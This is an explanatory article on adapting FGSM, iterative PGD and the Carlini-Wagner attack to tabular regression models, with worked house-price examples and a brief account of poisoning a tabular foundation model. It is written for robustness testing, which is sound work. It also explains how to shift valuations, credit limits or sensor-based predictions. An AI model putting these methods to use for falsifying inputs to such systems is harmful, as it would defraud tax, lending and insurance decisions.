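# Fast Gradient Sign Method and Carlini-Wagner attacks on tabular regression models

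## What is an adversarial attack on a tabular regression model?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes its output wrong. Two of the best-known methods for computing such a change are the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. Both were developed for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Much of the machine learning in finance and engineering instead uses tabular regression models, which take a row of a table, such as the floor area, age and location of a house, and return a number, such as a price. An attack on a tabular regression model alters the row to push the prediction away from the true value.

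In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish classification, which has discrete outputs, from regression, which has continuous ones. A predicted price is nearly always off by some amount, so the definitions developed for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong, need changes before they apply to regression.

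### From a table row to an error

A row is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), where each of the d entries is a feature. The row has a true value y, and the model f returns a prediction f(x). The residual r = f(x) − y is positive when the prediction is too high. The squared error r² is the same for over- and underestimates of equal size, and it gives large errors more weight than small ones. Training usually adjusts the model's parameters until the average squared error over known cases is low.

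The California housing dataset, a common practice set for regression, has 20,640 rows and eight numerical features, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.fetch_california_housing*. Each row describes a district, and the target is its median house value. A district at the median on three of the features has 5.23 rooms per household, 2.82 people per household and 1,166 inhabitants. If a hypothetical model predicts $210,000 for this district and the true value is $200,000, then with values in thousands of dollars, the residual is 10 and the squared error is 100.

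Attacks such as FGSM also need the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which lists how fast the prediction rises or falls as each feature increases slightly. If the invented model is linear, and its prediction rises by $20,000 for each unit of (scaled) rooms, falls by $30,000 for each unit of occupancy and rises by $2,000 for each unit of population, then its gradient is (20, −30, 2) everywhere, in thousands of dollars per unit. In a neural network the gradient differs from row to row, but standard software computes it the same way it computes the gradients for training. An attacker can use the gradient to see which features most affect the prediction and in which direction to change them.

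### What makes a change adversarial

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, defines an adversarial example for a classifier as an altered row that lies within a small distance of the original and that the model no longer labels correctly. This definition cannot be applied literally to regression, because the prediction f(x) differs from the true value y even on the unaltered row. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) raises the same problem, noting that regression has no agreed formal definition of an attack and no natural margin between a right answer and a wrong one.

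Researchers handle this in two ways. Some set no criterion for success and let the attacker make the error as large as possible. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018), an early study of neural networks that predict numbers from tables, takes this approach. Others count an attack as successful once the prediction has moved by more than a preset amount. *UniAda* (2026) does this for driving models that predict steering angles from camera images.

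Nguyen and Raff also point to a difference between classification and regression that no threshold removes. A good classifier should give the same label to a slightly altered photograph of a cat, but a good regression model should often give a slightly different answer to a slightly different row, since a bigger house really is worth more. A change in the prediction is therefore a fault only when it is larger than the change in the true value, and nobody has recorded the true value for an altered row. Nguyen and Raff assume that it stays the same, though they concede in a footnote that this is not strictly so. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) builds the same assumption into a formal definition, in which the attacker sees the model and the true value, then picks any input within a fixed distance of the original. The assumption is a fair approximation for tiny changes,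 but for larger ones, part of the "error" in an attacked prediction may be the model responding sensibly to a different house.

An attack also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to alter. In Nguyen and Raff's threat model, the attacker wants the largest possible squared error, knows the model, its weights and its training data, and may change every feature by up to 0.1 after scaling. An attack with this full knowledge is called white-box, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box assumptions favor the attacker, and the main reason for making them, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst case.

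FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters only the row given to a trained model at prediction time. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the examples from which the model learns. Regression models can be poisoned too, and *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) addresses this problem, but a defence against one kind of attack is little evidence of protection against the other. The distinction is less clear for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which read labelled example rows at prediction time, so an attacker can corrupt the examples without any retraining. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) planted 10 doctored rows among 2,000 such examples in a classification task on network traffic. TabPFN-2.5 then labelled about 96% of malicious records as harmless when they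 carried the attacker's marker. Because this attack corrupted the examples, a robustness score against FGSM would not have predicted the result.

### Three measures of size

A "small change" must be quantified, and three measures are common. For example, an attack might change the median district's scaled features by (+0.10, −0.10, +0.05), which means slightly more rooms, slightly fewer people per household, and slightly more inhabitants.

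- The L∞ size is the largest single change, here 0.10.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.15.
- The L0 size is the number of features altered, here 3.

The invented model's prediction rises by 20 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 5.1, or $5,100. The residual grows from 10 to 15.1, and the squared error grows from 100 to 228.

A change that lowers only occupancy, by 0.15, also has an L2 size of 0.15, but its L∞ size is 0.15, its L0 size is 1, and it raises the prediction by $4,500. An L∞ limit of 0.10 allows the three-feature change but not this one, while an L0 limit of 1 allows only this one. An L∞ limit, which the literature writes as ε and calls the budget, suits an attacker who can change every feature slightly, and an L0 limit suits one who can falsify only one or two entries. An L2 limit, written ρ below to distinguish it from ε, lets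 the attacker trade a large change in one feature against small changes in the rest.

The number of features also affects how large a perturbation can be. A budget of ε on each of d features allows a total Euclidean length of up to ε√d. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.36 for the 13 features of the Boston housing data in Nguyen and Raff's experiments and 1.96 for the 384 features of their CT-scan data. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that L∞ and L2 attacks on linear regression can behave in fundamentally different ways, and that under some conditions the error under attack grows without limit as the number of features increases, while the ordinary test error shrinks to zero.

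### What ε = 0.1 means in real units

Every pixel in an image uses the same brightness scale, usually 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 always means one step of brightness. Table columns measure different things, such as rooms, people or dollars, so a single ε makes sense only after rescaling. The two usual methods are min-max scaling and standardisation. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's minimum and divides by its range, so every value falls between 0 and 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. In the column's original units, a budget of ε permits a change of ε × (maximum − minimum) under min-max scaling and ε × standard deviation under standardisation.

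The two can lie very far apart. Summary statistics in Inria's *The California housing dataset* give the following for ε = 0.1.

| Feature (per district) | Middle half of districts | Allowed change, standardisation | Allowed change, min-max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms per household | 4.44 to 6.05 | 0.25 | 14.1 |
| Bedrooms per household | 1.01 to 1.10 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| People per household | 2.43 to 3.28 | 1.04 | 124 |
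| Population | 787 to 1,725 | 113 | 3,568 |

Under the same ε, an attacker can change the rooms column 57 times as much on min-max scaled data as on standardised data, because a few extreme districts stretch the range. One of them averages 142 rooms per household, which makes the range 141, although half of all districts lie within 1.6 rooms of each other. The attacker on min-max scaled data can therefore shift a value by 14.1 rooms, turning the median district's 5.2 rooms into 19.3, or into minus 8.9 if nobody clips the result to the observed range. It is unreasonable to assume that the true value stays the same after a change this large.

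Standardisation is the safer default here, though extreme values distort it too. Occupancy has a standard deviation of 10.4 people because one district is listed with 1,243 people per household. A tenth of that standard deviation is 1.04 people, which is wider than the range covering the middle half of districts. The change called "slight" in the last section cut the median district's occupancy from 2.82 people to 1.78. It is doubtful that such a district would still have the same house prices, but a reader who saw only "ε = 0.1" would have no reason to question it.

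Papers often report a budget and leave this conversion to the reader. Nguyen and Raff describe their inputs as normalised with training-set statistics, which could mean either formula. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* likewise uses ε = 0.1 for FGSM across four regression benchmarks, and 1/255 for its image data. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) is more informative because it reports how far each numerical feature moved relative to its own standard deviation, which reveals shifts that are large for a column whose values vary little.

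### Why anyone runs these attacks on tables

Some people benefit when a model's prediction changes. A homeowner would like a lower valuation for tax and a higher one for a mortgage. Applicants for credit or insurance supply much of the data that sets their limit or premium. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) describes an applicant who slightly inflates a reported income and turns a rejection into an approval. This is a classification example, but the same edit would raise a credit limit. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) proposes adversarial testing for models of credit risk, fraud, money laundering and insurance underwriting. In industrial settings, an attacker would alter sensor readings. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacks regression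 models that stand in for nuclear thermal-hydraulic simulations, where sensor calibration ranges and actuators limit the attacker, instead of the pixel bounds used in image attacks.

Fraudsters don't need to compute gradients to attack a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an analysis of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, without using optimisation. That case concerns image classification, and applicants who misreport their income may use even simpler methods. The stronger argument for FGSM and related attacks is that they help the defender, who owns the model and can compute its gradient, find out how bad an attack could be.

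Random noise is a poor substitute for that purpose. In the invented housing model, the worst change within ε = 0.1 moves the prediction by $5,200, whereas random changes within the same limits typically move it by about $2,100, up or down, because the effects of the features partly cancel. The gap grows with the number of features. For a linear model that weights 384 features equally, the worst case is about 34 times the typical effect of noise, so a tester who only adds random noise would judge such a model stable.

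Nassiri and colleagues measured this difference on real models, again in classification of network traffic. They computed a many-step gradient attack on a stand-in neural network, then replayed it on the target model. They counted how often the attack changed a previously correct label and compared that with random noise of equal L∞ size on standardised features. Against XGBoost, a widely used tree-based model, the attack changed 64.7% of labels and the noise 26.1% at ε = 0.5 on one dataset. Against another model, TabICL, on the second dataset, the attack's advantage over noise shrank from 35 percentage points at ε = 0.05 to less than one point at ε = 0.5, where noise alone did nearly as much damage. A high success rate at that large a budget is evidence that the model is fragile in general, but little evidence that the attack chose its changes well. The tests allowed changes to every feature,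 so the figures describe how the models behave, not what an intruder could achieve with real traffic.

Researchers also use FGSM and Carlini-Wagner partly for convenience, since both are standard baselines and public toolkits for generating adversarial examples are available. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) list several in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, CleverHans, Foolbox and TabularBench. The same paper warns that methods developed for images fit tables badly because they readily produce rows that break the rules of the data. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) illustrates this with FGSM on the Adult census dataset, where the altered rows move visibly away from the real ones.

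### How little of the evidence concerns regression

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found few attacks on tabular models that target regression. They searched four databases in February and March 2025, followed up citations, and ended with 53 papers that introduced 61 attacks. Of those, 58 target only classification. The other three are a 2020 attack that handles both tasks, a 2021 attack on regression, and a 2023 adaptation of iterative FGSM to regression. The review groups several attacks as descendants of Carlini-Wagner, all for classifiers.

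Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest three reasons why attacks on regression models are studied less than attacks on classifiers: few regression datasets are available, adversarial threats seem rarer in regression settings, and classification is simpler to study. The shortage of data is the least convincing reason, since Nguyen and Raff assembled five public regression datasets in 2018, two of them with more than 50,000 rows. It is hard to judge whether threats are rarer when so few people have looked for them. Simplicity probably explains the most, because classifiers, unlike regression models, have a ready-made definition of failure. Dyrmishi and colleagues also note that attackers could in theory adapt classification attacks by changing the objective, but that the theory and the means of evaluation are missing.

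The count somewhat understates the work on regression because the review included only papers that proposed a new attack. It left out those that mainly proposed a defence or ran existing attacks to test a model. These criteria exclude papers like Nguyen and Raff's study, which uses FGSM to test a defence. Even so, most numbers in the tabular literature come from classifiers, so a reader has to check which task each one comes from.

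Logistic regression, which is common in these studies, is a classifier despite its name. It computes the probability that a row belongs to a class, and Vassilev and colleagues place it among the models that learn a decision boundary. In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), its mean accuracy across 27 tabular classification datasets fell from 0.795 on unchanged rows to 0.684 under the harsher of two attacks. Those figures are shares of correct labels, so they don't measure how far an attacker could move a predicted price, which is the kind of value linear regression predicts.

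## How does the Fast Gradient Sign Method work when the output is a number?

FGSM is based on the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) that neural networks are fragile because they are too close to linear, rather than because they are extremely nonlinear. Designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around a given row, the change that most damages a linear approximation should also damage the network, and an attacker can find that change with a single gradient. This argument doesn't depend on the output being a category, so the method carries over to regression almost unchanged, though it has some new weaknesses there.

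### Deriving the step

A loss J(x, y) measures how bad the model's prediction is for a row x with true value y. In regression it is usually the squared error. The attacker looks for a change δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) that makes J(x + δ, y) as large as possible while no single δⱼ exceeds ε in absolute value. For a neural network this is hard to solve exactly, because the loss can have many peaks within the allowed region. FGSM replaces the loss with its straight-line approximation at x:

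J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The attacker cannot influence J(x, y), which leaves the sum, and each term of the sum involves only one feature. Under an L∞ limit the features don't compete for a shared allowance, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The product gⱼδⱼ is largest at δⱼ = +ε if gⱼ is positive and at δⱼ = −ε if gⱼ is negative. Together, these choices give the FGSM step:

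x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign function returns +1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the gradient g.

Moving every feature by the same amount is the best step only under an L∞ limit. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives a family of attacks by varying the limit, for regression as well as classification. If the limit is a Euclidean length ρ, the best step on the straight-line approximation points along the gradient, δ = ρg/‖g‖₂, so features with steeper gradients move more. If the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the best step changes only the feature with the steepest gradient, by the full amount allowed.

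Because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, rescaling a column does not change the direction in which the attack moves it. For a given model, the choice of whether ε refers to standardised or min-max scaled data affects only how far each feature moves. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a PyTorch tutorial on attacking an image classifier, relies on this when it computes the gradient on normalised images but adds ε on the original brightness scale. A rough gradient can also be enough, as long as most of its signs are right. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses a linear formula to estimate the gradient from a hidden layer's activations, which avoids the backward pass through the network.

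### What the residual does

For squared error, J = r², and the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as 2r∇f(x), where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the prediction. Since the factor 2|r| is positive, it has no effect on the signs, and the FGSM step becomes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(r) · sign(∇f(x))

If the prediction is too high, the attack pushes it higher, and if it is too low, the attack pushes it lower. The step doesn't depend on the size of the residual, so the attack makes the same change to a house's features whether the model overvalues the house by $1 or $100,000.

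The choice of loss matters little for the same reason. The gradient of the absolute error |r| is sign(r)∇f(x), which has the same signs as the gradient of the squared error, so it leads to the same attacked row. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of the two losses the developer used to train the model.

### A house-price model with three features

Suppose a linear model predicts a house's price in units of $100,000 from its floor area, age and plot size, all standardised:

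f(x) = 2 + 0.8 × area − 0.5 × age + 0.1 × plot size

One house has the row (1.0, 0.2, −0.5), so it is larger and slightly older than average, on a smaller plot. The model predicts 2 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 2.65, or $265,000. The true value is 2.5, so the residual is 0.15 and the squared error is 0.0225. The gradient of the loss is 2 × 0.15 times the weights. With ε = 0.1, FGSM makes these changes:

| Feature | Original value | Gradient of the loss | Attacked value | Effect on prediction |
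|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.1 | +0.08 |
| Age | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| Plot size | −0.5 | 0.03 | −0.4 | +0.01 |

The prediction rises by 0.14 to 2.79, or $279,000. The residual grows to 0.29 and the squared error to 0.0841, almost four times its original value, although the predicted price rises by only about 5%. The attack changes plot size as much as floor area, even though plot size contributes only a fourteenth of the effect. Under an L∞ limit, changing plot size doesn't reduce how much floor area can change, but a real applicant who has to falsify each entry would not change the plot size.

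If the true value were 2.8 instead, the residual would be −0.15 and every change would reverse. The attacked row would be (0.9, 0.3, −0.6), the prediction would fall to 2.51, and the absolute error would again be 0.29.

*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which applies FGSM to regression models for 5G network data, prints the FGSM formula without the "x +". This is probably a misprint, but anyone who coded it literally would replace the example house with the row (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The floor area would change by nine times the budget, and the model would predict 2.14, an error of 0.36, which is more than any permitted attack can cause.

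### Why FGSM is exact for linear models

For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the straight-line approximation of the prediction is the model itself. After a change δ, the residual is exactly r + w·δ. For every change within the budget,

|r + w·δ| ≤ |r| + |w₁δ₁| + … + |w_dδ_d| ≤ |r| + ε‖w‖₁

The first inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, and the second because no |δⱼ| exceeds ε. So no permitted change can produce an absolute error above |r| + ε‖w‖₁. FGSM sets δⱼ = ε · sign(r) · sign(wⱼ), which makes w·δ equal to sign(r) · ε‖w‖₁. This has the same sign as r, so the absolute error is exactly |r| + ε‖w‖₁, the worst case. In the house-price example, the bound is 0.15 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.29, as calculated above.

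*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) generalizes this result. Under an L2 limit, for instance, the Euclidean length of the weights replaces ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already pointed out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which is a classifier. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

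The formula also lets the owner of a linear regression model calculate the effect of the attack without running it. Each row's absolute error rises by ε‖w‖₁, in proportion to ε. Its squared error rises by 2|r|ε‖w‖₁ + (ε‖w‖₁)², where r is the row's error before the attack, so rows that the model already predicts badly add more to the increase in average squared error. A classifier's accuracy falls less evenly as ε grows, because it drops only when a row crosses a decision boundary. In Inkawhich's digit classifier, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered it by 22.

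For a fixed ε, the extra error can be reduced only by making the weights smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues show that training a linear model against its own worst case resembles the lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of absolute weights. They fitted both to data on 442 diabetes patients, using ten features to predict a disease progression score, and in both cases some weights fell to exactly zero. Smaller weights may also worsen predictions on unaltered rows. In *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024) work out the most robustness that a linear model can have at a given level of ordinary accuracy. They find that in some settings a model can be robust without losing accuracy, while in others a tradeoff may be unavoidable.

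### When the gradient is zero

FGSM needs the true value y, which a real attacker often doesn't have. For example, nobody knows the sale price of a house that is still on the market. An attacker who assumes the model is roughly right can use its prediction as y instead. This usually works with classifiers, because the loss for the predicted class still has a slope, but it fails with squared error. If y = f(x), then r = 0, so the gradient 2r∇f(x) is zero for every feature and FGSM returns the original row.

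In the house-price example, an attacker who used 2.65 as the label would leave the input unchanged, even though a change within the budget can move the prediction by 0.14 in either direction. This is worse for a tester than a failed attack, because the code would run without an error and the results would make the model look perfectly robust.

Balda and colleagues encountered this problem in image colourisation, a regression task in which a model adds colour to a grey picture and the true colours are generally unknown. They address it by computing the gradient at a random point near the original input. Suppose the random change to the example house is (0.02, −0.03, 0.05), which raises the prediction by 0.036. The residual measured from the old prediction is then +0.036, so the gradient is no longer zero and FGSM pushes the predicted price up. If the random change had lowered the prediction,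 FGSM would have pushed the predicted price down.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) addresses a similar problem in classifiers. Its training method looks for the change to the input that most alters the model's own output, so it can use unlabelled data. The difference between the old and new outputs is smallest when the change is zero, so its slope there is also zero. The method therefore uses the curvature to find the direction in which the difference grows fastest. It does this with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix.

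A regression model with one output allows a simpler solution. To a first approximation, a change δ moves the prediction by ∇f(x)·δ. This shift is largest in size at δ = +ε · sign(∇f(x)) and δ = −ε · sign(∇f(x)). A tester can therefore take the gradient of the prediction instead of the loss, try both changes, and keep the one that moves the prediction further. This requires one gradient and two extra predictions. The shortcut doesn't work for models with many outputs, such as those for colourisation. Balda and colleagues note that the corresponding L∞ problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

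An attacker may not need to know y. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* measures the damage from an attack both against a row's recorded value, which includes random variation, and against the average value of all rows with the same inputs. When the error is absolute, the worst-case damage measured against the recorded value exceeds the worst-case damage measured against the average by at most the average size of the random variation. If a model predicts well and its data contain little random variation, its own prediction is a reasonable substitute for y, provided the attacker avoids the zero gradient.

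Decision trees and tree-based models such as XGBoost have zero gradients almost everywhere for a different reason: their predictions stay constant over a range of inputs and then jump. This is true even when the attacker knows the true value, and a small random change to the input rarely helps. That is a good reason to use a stand-in neural network, as Nassiri and colleagues did against XGBoost.

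### When the model is curved

FGSM can also choose the weaker of the two directions. Suppose floor area has diminishing returns in a nonlinear model, so that changing the standardised area by δ moves the predicted price by δ − 3δ², in units of $100,000. With ε = 0.1, a larger area raises the prediction by 0.07 and a smaller area lowers it by 0.13. If the model overvalues the house by 0.01, or $1,000, FGSM raises the area and the error becomes 0.08. Lowering the area would have made the error 0.12. FGSM's error is a third smaller than the largest possible because the method uses only the slope at the original row and ignores the curvature.

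In this example, FGSM chooses the weaker direction whenever the model overvalues the house by less than 0.03. This problem is most likely with accurate models, because their residuals are small. It is a reason to always try both directions, even when the true value is known. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) proves a related result for logistic regression, a classifier. When two steps along the weights are equal and opposite, the step towards the decision boundary changes the predicted probabilities more.

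A single step can also go too far. Suppose that changing the area by δ changes the prediction by δ − 12δ², and that the model overvalues the house by 0.15. The slope is positive at the start, so FGSM raises the area by the full 0.1. But the prediction peaks at a change of about 0.04 and then falls. At 0.1 it is 0.02 below where it started, so the attack has reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.13. A step of 0.04 would have raised the error to 0.171.

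These failures occur because FGSM was "designed to be fast, rather than optimal", as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, puts it. Using FGSM both to train a model and to test it can make the model seem much more robust than it is. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that some image classifiers trained on one-step attacks seemed robust to FGSM but had zero accuracy under a seven-step attack. The training had made the single step ineffective, but small changes to the inputs could still fool the classifiers.

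### Taking several smaller steps

The usual remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which works as follows for a step size α smaller than ε:

1. Start at the original row x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current row, and move every feature by α in the direction of its sign.
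3. If a feature has moved more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. If it has left the valid range for its column, put it back within that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

An attack on tabular data needs to clip each column to its own valid range, converted to the scaled units, whereas image attacks typically clip every pixel to the interval from 0 to 1.

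PGD, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made a standard test, has the same core. In its common form, it adds a random start:

1. Add a random number between −ε and +ε to each feature of x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current row, and move every feature by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the row back onto the allowed region, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted row.
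4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If there is time, begin again from other random starts and keep the row with the largest error.

*Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples* (2021) distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative method by its random starting point and its use of projection instead of clipping. Under an L∞ limit, projection and clipping are the same operation, so the only difference is the random start. The names are also used inconsistently. Nguyen and Raff tested their regression networks with an attack they call PGD, using ten steps of 0.025 within a limit of 0.1, but it starts at the original row, so it is actually the basic iterative method.

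Their printed formula, like the one in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also shows the gradient at the original row x at every step. This is presumably shorthand. If the code reused the first gradient, every step would go in the same direction, and ten steps would end at the same row as FGSM.

Small steps solve the overshooting problem in the example above. With α = 0.02, the floor area moves to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.06 above its original value, where the slope has turned negative. The attack then steps back to 0.04 and keeps alternating between 0.04 and 0.06. The largest error it reaches is 0.171, compared with 0.13 for FGSM. Because the attack may end on the row with the smaller error of the two, a tester should keep the row with the largest error, not the last one.

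Small steps alone don't correct a wrong choice of direction. In the example with diminishing returns, the basic iterative method starts with the same residual of 0.01 as FGSM, moves up, and ends with the same error of 0.08. A random start helps because it can change the residual's sign. About 45% of starting points bring the prediction below the true value, and from there PGD moves down and reaches the larger error of 0.12. Ten independent starts would all miss this larger error only about once in 400 attempts. Trying both directions takes less computation and is more reliable for this simple curve, but random starts also help on surfaces with several peaks.

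Iterating gains nothing on a linear model. The signs of the weights never change, so the basic iterative method ends at the same row as FGSM if it takes enough steps to reach the limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.025, reaching the limit takes four steps from the original row and up to eight from a random start. If PGD finds much larger errors than FGSM on the same rows, the model is noticeably nonlinear within the budget.

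### Steering the prediction towards a chosen value

A targeted attack steers the model's output towards a chosen value. A homeowner who wants a lower tax valuation needs this kind of attack if the model already overvalues the house, because ordinary FGSM would raise the prediction further. In the general form given in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker computes the loss as if the target were the right answer, then subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss falls.

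In regression, the attacker can set the target at f(x) + t, where t is the desired shift, positive or negative. With squared error, the gradient of the loss at the original row is −2t∇f(x), and subtracting the sign step gives:

x′ = x + ε · sign(t) · sign(∇f(x))

This formula doesn't use the true value, and its gradient at the original row is zero only if t is zero or the model is flat there. The targeted attack therefore avoids the zero-gradient problem. A tester can run it once with a positive t and once with a negative t to cover both directions.

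*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes an iterative version for models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from recordings of brain activity. It replaces the squared error with the loss max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0}, which is how much further the prediction must rise to reach a total increase of t. The attack takes small steps up the gradient of the prediction, keeps the change to each feature within the budget, and stops once the loss reaches zero. A mirrored version lowers the prediction.

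Suppose an attacker wants to raise the predicted price of the example house from 2.65 to at least 2.75, so t = 0.1. With α = 0.02, each step raises the prediction by 0.02 × 1.4 = 0.028, and the fourth step brings it to 2.762. The attack then stops, having changed each feature by 0.08. With the squared error, it would keep alternating between 2.734 and 2.762, because that loss also penalises going past the target. One full FGSM step would have reached 2.79 and used more of the budget than necessary.

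To shift a linear model's output by t, an attack needs ε, the most it may change any feature, to be at least |t|/‖w‖₁, where w is the model's weight vector. Here, a shift of 0.1 requires an ε of at least 0.1/1.4, or about 0.071. A shift of 0.2 requires about 0.143, so no attack can achieve it with ε = 0.1. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the change with the smallest Euclidean length.

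The number of steps can also limit how far a feature moves, even when ε allows more. Meng and colleagues searched over values of ε from 0.001 to 0.03, but with 25 steps of 0.001, a feature can move by only 0.025. Raising ε from 0.027 to 0.03 therefore could not have made their attack stronger.

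## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack work, and how is it adapted to regression?

FGSM and PGD maximize the error within a fixed perturbation budget. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker instead chooses a wrong output and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. The size of that change measures how far a row is from that particular failure. One component of the attack relies on class scores, which a regression model does not have.

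### Distance plus a penalty

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to assign an image x to class k. The ideal attack would find the closest image x′ that the model assigns to k, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Standard optimisers cannot handle this condition directly because it is highly nonlinear. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore replaces it with a penalty P(x′), which is zero or negative only when the model outputs class k. The L2 version of the attack minimises

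‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · P(x′)

The first term is the squared Euclidean length of the change, and the constant c sets the weight of the penalty. The objective is lowest when the image is almost unchanged if c is too small. If c is very large, the search reduces the penalty as fast as possible, and the distance has little influence on it.

Carlini and Wagner compute the penalty from the logits, which are the scores that a classifier gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. Writing Zᵢ for the logit of class i, the penalty is

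P(x′) = max{ max_{i≠k} Zᵢ(x′) − Z_k(x′), −κ }

If the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for horse, and the attacker wants the model to predict "dog", the penalty is 5 − 3 = 2. It reaches zero when the dog logit equals the highest other logit. The confidence setting κ is the lead the search tries to give the dog logit. At κ = 0 a tie is enough, which gives the smallest change. At κ = 20 the dog logit must lead by 20, which requires a larger change but makes the altered image more likely to fool a second model too.

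Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate penalties on 1,000 random cases and report a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and the penalty used in earlier attacks, performed poorly. They explain that along a straight line from the original image to the altered one, the target's logit changes almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at the start. A penalty based on probabilities therefore needs an enormous c to start the search, and that c is far too large once the curve steepens.

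### Keeping the input in range

Clipping each pixel after every step would keep it between 0 and 1, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel as x′ⱼ = ½(tanh ωⱼ + 1) and let the optimiser change ωⱼ. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in range whatever value ωⱼ takes. For a table, a tester can use the same idea with each column's minimum lⱼ and maximum uⱼ:

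x′ⱼ = lⱼ + (uⱼ − lⱼ) · ½(tanh ωⱼ + 1)

One drawback is that tanh flattens near its limits, so a feature that starts at its column's minimum or maximum barely responds to changes in ωⱼ. Tables often contain many of these values, such as the zeros in a column of counts.

The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but more slowly. They ran Adam for 10,000 steps, although 1,000 steps came within 5% of the optimum in 92% of cases. Because gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, they also describe starting from several random points near the original image.

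The search treats pixel values as continuous, so the attacker has to round them to whole brightness levels afterwards. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack, in which case Carlini and Wagner adjust one pixel at a time to restore it. Rounding is a bigger problem for tabular data, because adding or removing one bedroom is a much coarser change than one level of brightness.

### Searching for c

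In Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the code for the L2 attack, the search for c works as follows:

1. Start with a small c, by default 0.001, and run the optimiser from the original input.
2. If the run never reaches the target class, record this c as the lower bound and multiply it by ten.
3. Once a run succeeds, record its c as the upper bound and try the midpoint between the bounds.
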